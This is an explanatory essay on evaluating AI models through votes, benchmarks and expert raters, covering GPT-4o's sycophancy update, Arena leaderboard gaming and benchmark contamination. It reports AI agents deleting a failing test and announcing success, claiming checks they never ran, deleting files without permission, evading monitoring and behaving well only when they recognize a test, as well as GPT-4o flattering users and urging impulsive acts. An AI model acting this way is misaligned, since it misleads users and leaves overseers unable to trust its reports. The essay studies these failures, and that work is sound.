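On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed its system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

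OpenAI published two explanations within days. The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the training, which had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained why the checks before release hadn't stopped the update:

| Check | What it involved | What it found |
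|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Question sets on mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good results |
| A/B test | A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked freely with the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | Not part of the release process | – |

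OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy and were researching emotional reliance, but neither was covered by the tests required for a new version. The expert testers did not name sycophancy as the problem either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed good results from automated tests and A/B tests against the testers' vague unease, launched the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, considered trusting those results over the testers the biggest mistake.

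The case is partly an argument against human preference. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and user preferences then helped get it approved. But OpenAI says only that these ratings probably contributed to the problem, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. The fixed tests also missed the problem, and people talking to the model without a script came closest to catching it.

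A benchmark can only find faults that someone thought of beforehand, but once a fault is known, a developer can test every later version for it in the same way. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to its staff's hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early.

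### Expert raters

Raters who know a subject should catch more errors in answers about it. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) applied this idea to work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience compared a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons.

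The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's contractors did when rating InstructGPT. Each verdict also combined appearance with accuracy, as an ordinary vote does. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy.

Careful expert judgment is also expensive. A comparison in *GDPval* took more than an hour on average. At £60 an hour, the 1,450 comparisons needed to detect a 55–45 preference would cost at least £87,000. That is a hundred times what the same number of quick judgments would cost at HUMAINE's rate.

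However, experts can notice differences that benchmarks miss. Suppose two models score equally on a set of multiple-choice exams, and the company asks each to write career plans for ten difficult clients. Experienced careers advisers then grade the plans by hand. A client who asks about changing jobs may be mainly worried about debt. If one model's plan addresses that worry and the other's just lists vacancies, the advisers would grade the first much higher.

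A model can't make that mistake on a multiple-choice exam, because someone else has already chosen the question and the answers to consider. These advisers' grades would reflect their own standards, which others might not share. But a company that relied only on the exams would have no reason to look for a difference. Replacing the advisers with an LLM judge would be risky, since Arena (2026) found that such judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people do.

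### What agents leave out

Even an expert can't tell from a finished report whether the model ran the checks it describes. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes a coding agent that had to update a set of tests. It failed to convert one, deleted it, and then announced "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick. The deletion appears in the agent's reasoning, which a busy user may never open.

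In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang and colleagues at the research organization Transluce used an LLM judge to search the full records of 8,600 real coding sessions for such overselling and for attempts to evade monitoring. They found severe cases of each in around 2% of sessions. They counted a case as severe if the misbehavior was flagrant or had significant consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into a live product. They took particular care to avoid false alarms among the severe cases, so they may have missed some real ones.

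*Agents of Chaos* describes similar behavior outside coding. Twenty researchers worked with agents for two weeks, and in several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the system's state showed that it had not. The eleven case studies show that this happens, but not how often.

User feedback is a poor way to find unfinished work that an agent hides. The agent leaderboard that Arena launched in June 2026 assigns models to sessions at random and at first used five signals. Three depend on the user's reaction: whether the user marks the task as a success, whether praise outnumbers complaints, and whether the user accepts corrections. The other two come from the computer: how quickly the agent recovers from failed commands, and whether it tries to use tools that don't exist. If an agent hides unfinished work well enough, the user will approve it and the leaderboard will count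 a success. Arena has seen agents present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing", though this is rarer than openly leaving part of a task undone.

In October 2026 Arena published a separate Alignment Index, which compares the behavior of 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and scores have improved from one generation to the next. But leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks that they never ran.

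Good behavior and skill don't always go together. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting second of 69 entries on 22 November, with 1,380 points, and GPT-6.1 Sol at the same setting thirteenth, with 1,241. Newer models had joined by then, which explains some of Sol's low rank but not the 139-point gap. A company choosing an agent to handle customers' files would want to see both indexes.

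The Alignment Index is realistic, but it is not strictly a benchmark because every session is different. *ODCV-Bench* instead puts agents into 40 invented scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one version of each scenario the agent is explicitly told to meet the target, and in the other it is only under pressure to do so. According to a summary by tiny-automates, in *New Benchmark Reveals High Rates of Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations*, violation rates for 12 models ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine of the models between 30% and 50%. If each of the 80 versions ran once, a rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 11 points, which would be small enough to tell the best model from the worst but too large to rank most of the nine.

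### Harm too rare for votes

Suppose a career-advice model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000, perhaps to someone who mentions suicidal thoughts after losing a job. Suppose voters always notice and choose the other answer. Against an otherwise equal rival, the model's share of votes falls from 50% to 49.95%, or about a third of a rating point. By the formula for vote counts, detecting that difference would take about 10.5 million decisive votes, which is more than five months of all voting on Arena at its 2025 pace.

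A fixed test avoids the wait by presenting the dangerous situation every time. How many trials it needs depends on the failure rate the evaluator wants to rule out. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator needs enough trials to bring that chance below 5%, which takes about 3/p:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
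|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The result applies only to situations like those in the test. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, warn that purpose-written test prompts can be narrow or unrepresentative, and that models may recognize them as tests. A model that behaves well because it has recognized a test may pass 3,000 trials and still fail with a customer. Sheahan and Carroll recommend looking at real conversations as well, so the company could draw its 299 prompts from conversations in which customers were in distress, with their permission and their names removed.

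An average failure rate is also the wrong measure when someone is trying to cause harm, because they will look for the one prompt that works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, therefore estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Preference votes could not provide this estimate, and attackers would presumably vote for a model that helped them.

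### Using fixed tests for facts, limits and new versions

The company can't leave several of its questions to voters. To test factual accuracy, it could write 300 career questions, look up the answers and record when each answer needs checking again. Customers don't ask multiple-choice questions, so the model should answer in ordinary prose, and a judge only has to check whether the required fact is there and correct. This test can catch omissions that Arena's fact-checking misses. An answer that leaves out the qualification a nurse needs would fail, even if it contains no false statements.

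The company should set a minimum safety level for each kind of harm. The Risk Index in AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* averages the scores from six tests, which cover risks as different as help with dangerous biology and overconfidence on academic questions. On its scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, a model that scores 10 on every test has the same average as a model that scores 0 on five tests and 60 on the sixth. The average is convenient for a public ranking, but the 60 matters more for a release decision, especially if it is the biology score.

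Fixed questions are also the best way to check whether a new version is worse. To test for sycophancy, the company could write 500 career dilemmas, each in two forms with identical facts. For example, in one form an excited customer plans to leave a nursing course to become an airline pilot, and in the other the customer neutrally describes the same plan as a friend's. The model fails if it judges the plan more favorably when the customer is excited.

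Suppose the new version fails on 40 dilemmas that the old one passed, and passes 15 that the old one failed. That is 25 more failures out of 500 dilemmas, an increase of 5 percentage points. The standard error is √(40 + 15)/500, or 1.5 points, so the increase is far more than chance would explain. The company would know this before any customer saw the new version, whereas an A/B test might well have shown that customers enjoyed the encouragement.

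A company that uses a test like this still has reason to have people explore each version freely, since the next fault may be one nobody has written questions for. When testers say a version feels off, the company can ask for examples and turn them into questions for the next release.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore raise a model's safety scores by making it bigger, and present an improvement in general capability as progress in safety. The paper argues that safety research needs measures clearly separable from general capability.

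Later results suggest that the problem varies a lot between tests. Desai and colleagues found that scores for privacy and unsafe behavior fell as capability rose, and ODCV-Bench's results reportedly show that strong reasoning does not ensure safety. The objection is more plausible for tests of truthfulness or calibration, since a model that knows more is wrong less often.

Capability and safety scores can also rise together for separate reasons, because newer models are usually more capable and their developers may have worked harder on safety. Arena's finding that agents behave better with each generation could reflect greater capability, more work on safety, or both.

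One way to separate safety from capability is to check whether a model is safer than its capability would predict. Suppose that, across many models, each additional point of capability goes with 0.8 more points on a safety test. If a new version gains 10 points in capability and 9 in safety, capability accounts for 8 of the 9, and only the last point might be due to better safety training. With few models or large errors in the scores, even that point could be noise.

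How much this matters depends on what someone wants to claim. A laboratory that claims a better method of safety training needs the adjusted figure. The company selling career advice mainly needs to know whether its model gives dangerous advice to people in distress. If a more capable model gives such advice less often, customers are safer whatever the reason, so the company should base its release decision on the unadjusted failure rate.

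## Keeping votes and test scores from being gamed

Suppose the company selling career advice writes 27 new versions of its model's system prompt and has people compare each one with the current version, collecting 400 decisive votes per comparison. If none of the 27 is better or worse than the current version, each has a true vote share of 50%, and its measured share has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The luckiest will still get about 55%, which the company could easily mistake for an improvement.

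The company would be misleading itself by accident, but a developer that wants a high rank on a public leaderboard can get the same boost on purpose. It can also tune its model to the voters or the test. Outsiders can plant votes, and test questions can leak.

### The luckiest of many variants

When a developer tests several equally good variants and publishes only the best result, that result will usually be too high. For 27 variants, the expected excess is about two standard errors. On Arena, a rating based on v decisive votes against well-measured, evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 347/√v points, which gives these figures:

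| Equal variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

New votes correct for the luck involved in picking the top-scoring variant. If the best of 27 variants scores 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, and the site adds 27,000 new votes to the same total, the excess falls to about 1 point. The company can also set aside the 400 votes that picked the winner and collect new ones for a final comparison.

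Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is usually genuine. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants and the measurement noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best measured rating will be about 28 points above the average variant's true rating. About 14 of those points are a real advantage, and the rest are luck.

Picking the best of several model variants also inflates benchmark scores. If 27 equally good variants answer the same 1,000 questions, and any two of them get different results on 100 of those questions, the best will score about 1.4 percentage points too high.

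### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena let a few large developers benefit from this kind of selection. They combined several sources covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. In battles they collected from the site themselves, they found 27 anonymous Meta models in March 2025, just before Meta launched Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. Arena published scores only for models that developers later released.

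The researchers estimate the benefit at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Both figures come from simulations, so they depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

They also tried it on the real site by entering two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model from Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

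Singh and colleagues' other main complaint was unequal access to data. Individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Extra battles give a developer more prompts to learn from, though they don't raise a rating by themselves. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them.

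Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. It had retired 88% to 89% of the open models and 80% of the proprietary ones, a modest difference. Retirement can still distort a ranking when the prompts change. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues retired one halfway through, just as a different kind of task became common, and the final order changed.

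Several of the authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the study began after they noticed that one of those models appeared unusually rarely. They disclose this, and most of their counts don't depend on their motives.

### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena replied that the simulated gains had nothing to do with its real data. It estimated that a developer that tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as fresh votes arrive. The table above gives 14 points for that case, or about 12 if a quarter of the votes are ties, so Arena's figure is plausible as an estimate of the gain from luck alone.

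Arena also objected that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. They did, and with margins of about 20 points, two copies of one model will typically score about 12 points apart. But the objection doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from this noise.

Arena's better argument is that any larger gain has to come from a better model, and that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Arena also points out that AI companies test many variations privately anyway. The argument is reasonable as long as "better" means preferred by Arena's voters, since the 14 genuine points in the earlier example could come from clearer explanations or from more emoji.

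The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test several variants. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025. Both could be right, because a policy open to everyone mostly helps developers that know about it and have many models to test.

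In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) thought Arena had avoided the main issue in its first responses. He wanted a note beside each leading model stating how many variants its developer had tested and how the other variants had scored.

Arena has since adopted some of the recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, compares with them as follows:

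| Recommendation from Singh and colleagues | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant | Developers get the results privately and can withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no stated number |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Favor battles that reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
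| List all retired models | Public list |

Arena's most useful change, which Singh and colleagues had not asked for, is to mark the score of every model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes come in. Arena first promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, but its changelog says it has used the broader rule since 18 September 2025. The new rule deals with luck fairly well, but it doesn't tell readers how many variants a developer tried, which they would need to know to judge how closely a model has been fitted to Arena's voters.

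### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it in second place. That version wasn't available to download, and the standard version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Arena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoji. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

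Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained its models on test sets. He blamed uneven quality on services that had not yet set up the new models properly. Setup problems might explain some of the poor answers people got in the first days, but they don't explain why Meta entered a different model.

Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth. If the two versions had similar knowledge, length and formatting probably explain only part of the gap between them, and voters may also have liked the experimental version's chatty tone. The Decoder notes that many models' scores were close together, so a gap of 30 places may represent a smaller difference in quality than it suggests.

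A developer can now get a score before release only if it confirms in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version. This closes the loophole Meta used, but a developer can still release a model tuned to please Arena's voters.

### When a few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings.

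| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Arena, images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Both votes in the first row were upsets. One version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without those defeats it would have overtaken another version of GPT-4. An upset changes ratings a lot because the formula compares each result with the expected one. A model with a 90% chance of winning loses far more from a defeat than it gains from a victory.

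Even so, for a model with 3,000 battles, removing one such defeat raises the rating by only about a quarter of a point. The two versions of GPT-4 must have been nearly tied, and their margins of error would already have shown that first place was undecided. Huang and colleagues also removed the most damaging votes they could find, whereas removing two votes at random would almost never have mattered.

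They suggest that MT-Bench is sturdier because it has expert raters and carefully designed questions. But it also has only six models, and its top two may have been further apart. They found that rankings are more fragile when scores are close. A reader of a leaderboard should therefore treat models with overlapping margins of error as tied.

### Careless and dishonest votes

Some visitors vote without reading the answers. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) found that if 10% of votes come from people who are indifferent or trying to promote a model, some models can move by up to five places in the rankings.

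Dishonest voters can distort rankings more than indifferent ones. If 10% of voters choose at random, a model that would have won 60% of its decisive votes wins 59%. All the gaps between models shrink a little, and only models that were already close are likely to change places. But if 10% of the votes in a model's battles always go to that model, a 50% share becomes 55%. That is a gain of about 35 rating points, which could move the model up many places near the top of Arena's crowded leaderboard.

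It is hard to say how many of Arena's votes are careless. Surge AI checked 500 and disagreed with 52% of them, but it sells human ratings and has an interest in finding fault. Arena's voters also agreed with the Berkeley students more often than Surge AI's result would suggest, although those students judged models that were much easier to tell apart.

Planted votes are a more serious threat. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few hundred, among 1.7 million, were enough to change the top ranks significantly. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, published a broader test in November 2026. They used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and calculated how far someone could raise a chosen model:

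| Type of manipulation | Largest gain |
|---|---|
| Planted votes, up to 10% of the total | 20 places |
| Extra prompts of a kind that suits the model, up to 10% of the total | 15 places |
| Extra copies of another model | 15 places |
| Extra prompts and extra models together | 45 places |

These are the largest gains for any model, and most were smaller. Adding models typically moved the chosen model up one to seven places. Planted votes had more effect on a model when many rivals scored just above it.

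Fleisig and colleagues didn't try any of this on the live site. They found that the number of planted votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the leaderboard's size. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 10% of that would be over 500,000. Its smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and web search, have about as many votes as the test data and are easier targets.

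### What an eighteenth-century voting rule has to do with it

Adding a third model can change the order of two others. Fleisig and colleagues explain this with the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. When all pairs of models are compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry formula also ranks models by their average success against all the others.

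Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer B to A, so B wins a two-way contest. Then C joins. A's 45 supporters rank the candidates A, C, B, and B's 55 supporters rank them B, A, C. If a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0, A gets 45 × 2 + 55 × 1 = 145 points and B gets 55 × 2 = 110. A now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

If a single number described each model perfectly, adding model C would change the order of models A and B only by chance. But a model can do better against some opponents than others, so adding C can change the order even when nobody is gaming the leaderboard. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time, some of the remaining models moved by up to four places. Removing the same number of battles at random reproduced only part of this movement.

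The mix of prompts also changes without any manipulation. Singh and colleagues found that Chinese prompts made up 5% to 7% of Arena's total in 2023, rose to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. Those shifts would have raised and then lowered the standing of an unchanged model that is good at Chinese.

Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically unusual. Fleisig and colleagues suggest verified accounts, which would make it harder for one person to vote many times. Neither measure would stop someone who votes honestly but chooses prompts that favor one model. A site can limit their effect by grouping similar prompts and giving each group a fixed weight.

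To protect against added models, a site can refuse to accept many similar entries from one developer. It can also give less weight to wins by low-ranked models, much as elections in Nauru count a second-place ranking as half a vote and a third-place ranking as a third of a vote. In the test, this weighting reduced the largest gain from added models from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

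### Leaked questions and new tests

Contamination distorts benchmark scores as bad votes distort preference rankings. Suppose a model knows enough to answer 70% of a subject's questions but has also memorized the answers to a random 10% of the test. It gets all of those right and 70% of the others, so it scores 73%. It would score 70% on a new set of equally hard questions. An evaluator would need about 4,700 questions in each set to detect that difference reliably, so mild contamination can easily go unnoticed.

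To measure contamination, researchers at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K and checked that people found them about as hard as the originals (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, while leading models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to lose more, which suggests partial memorization. Even the models whose scores were inflated by contamination could solve many of the new problems.

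Once a test rewritten in this way is published, its new questions can leak too. *LiveBench* therefore keeps adding questions based on recent material, such as new mathematics competitions and news articles. But a score on this month's questions isn't directly comparable with one on last year's unless some models answer both sets. An evaluator can also keep the questions private, as the career-advice company could with its 300 factual questions, though outsiders then can't check the answer key for mistakes. A private test can still leak if the evaluator sends it to a developer's servers, so the contract should forbid the developer from storing the questions or training on them.

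Live voting can also be gamed, even though it has no answer key to memorize, because some prompts recur. A developer who has one month's prompts can train a model on them to prepare for some of the next month's. Singh and colleagues analyzed 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere had received through Arena and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

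### Tuning to the test and choosing what to report

A developer can raise a score without seeing the actual questions by training on very similar ones. To measure this, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of the training material came from Arena. They tested them on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, and on MMLU:

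| Share of training material from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model had learned the peculiarities of the test and little of general use. However, training on conversations was unlikely to raise MMLU scores anyway, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence of overfitting. The Arena material may have made the model better at conversation in general. Difficult chat prompts from another source would have been a better check.

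As Arena pointed out, the experiment involved no human votes, so it can't show a gain on Arena itself. It is still good evidence of how far a developer can raise a score on a fixed test with suitable training data.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and the gap between their scores on each has a standard error of 1.5 points. If one developer reports only the five benchmarks where its model compares best, that model will appear to lead by an average of about 1.8 points.

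Meta went further with Llama 4, according to Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun said on leaving the company that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single model produced all the reported scores.

The remedy is to have someone other than the developer run one released version on a list of tests chosen in advance. Independent evaluators make mistakes too. The company Artificial Analysis first gave Scout, another Llama 4 model, 36 points on its combined index, then raised the score to 43 after it began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A". Publishing the model's raw answers lets others find errors like this.

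### Arena's paying customers

Developers that test their own models have a conflict of interest. Arena has a less direct one, because it sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks. It has promised to use the same method for customers and non-customers, and it has published part of the data and the code that calculates the ratings.

These safeguards make it hard to favor a customer by changing how rankings are calculated. They offer less protection against biased decisions about which votes to filter out, how often to show a model and when to retire it. Outsiders can recalculate a ranking from the published votes, but they can't check the votes Arena doesn't publish.

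Customers can also gain an advantage even if Arena doesn't favor them. They pay for detailed information about what Arena's users like, which can help them tune their models to those users. Under its policy, Arena also shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve. So even when votes are counted accurately, the ratings may overstate the quality of models from the companies that have studied the voters most closely.

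*The Leaderboard Illusion* came out several months before Arena began selling its service, so it can't show whether payment affects the rankings. An outside auditor with access to all the votes and to records of filtering and retirement could check by comparing how Arena treats customers and non-customers. Arena could also publish a list of its customers next to the leaderboard.

### When votes and benchmarks move apart

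The same kinds of problem leave different traces in votes and in test scores:

| Problem | Sign in votes | Sign in benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| Luck from testing many variants | The rating falls as fresh votes arrive | The score falls on new questions |
| Tuning | Voters like the model much more than experts do | The score rises on one test but not on others of the same skill |
| Bad data | A few accounts or one kind of prompt account for the lead | The score falls more than other models' scores on rewritten questions |
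| A special version of the model | The released version gets a lower rating | Outsiders can't reproduce the score |

Outsiders can investigate faults in a public benchmark more easily than suspicious voting, since anyone can rerun the questions or write new ones. For the most part, only the site that holds the account records can see suspicious voting, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that planted votes are hard to detect if many people share the work of casting them. But a leaked question can inflate many models' scores for years, whereas a live site can dilute bad votes with new ones.

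A large disagreement between votes and test scores can reveal a problem that neither reveals alone. If a company predicts ratings from benchmark scores with a typical error of 60 points, a model rated 150 points above its prediction deserves a closer look, but a 30-point gap is within the usual error.

If votes rise while test scores stay flat, the developer may have tuned the model to please voters, as OpenAI did unintentionally with GPT-4o. The developer may also have made the answers clearer, which few benchmarks would detect. Expert raters can help determine which happened. If test scores rise while votes stay flat, the questions may have leaked, or the model may have improved at something voters rarely ask about, such as competition mathematics. Testing the model on new questions would help distinguish these explanations. *RSI Arena* found no clear relation between changes in votes and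 changes in benchmark scores, even though nobody had accused the agents of cheating, so a disagreement between the two is a reason to investigate but not evidence of fraud.

Agreement between votes and test scores can also be misleading. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena, so a developer that trains on Arena's data could raise both its votes and its Arena-Hard score. The score would then add little independent support to the votes. A test of the same skill with questions from elsewhere would be more informative.

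Comparing votes with benchmarks would not have been enough in the Maverick case, because the model's test results looked respectable. Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points, just behind GPT-4o's 50 and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its standing with voters became clear only when Arena collected votes on the version Meta had released. The career-advice company should likewise run its private questions and its final round of votes on the exact model and system prompt its customers will use.
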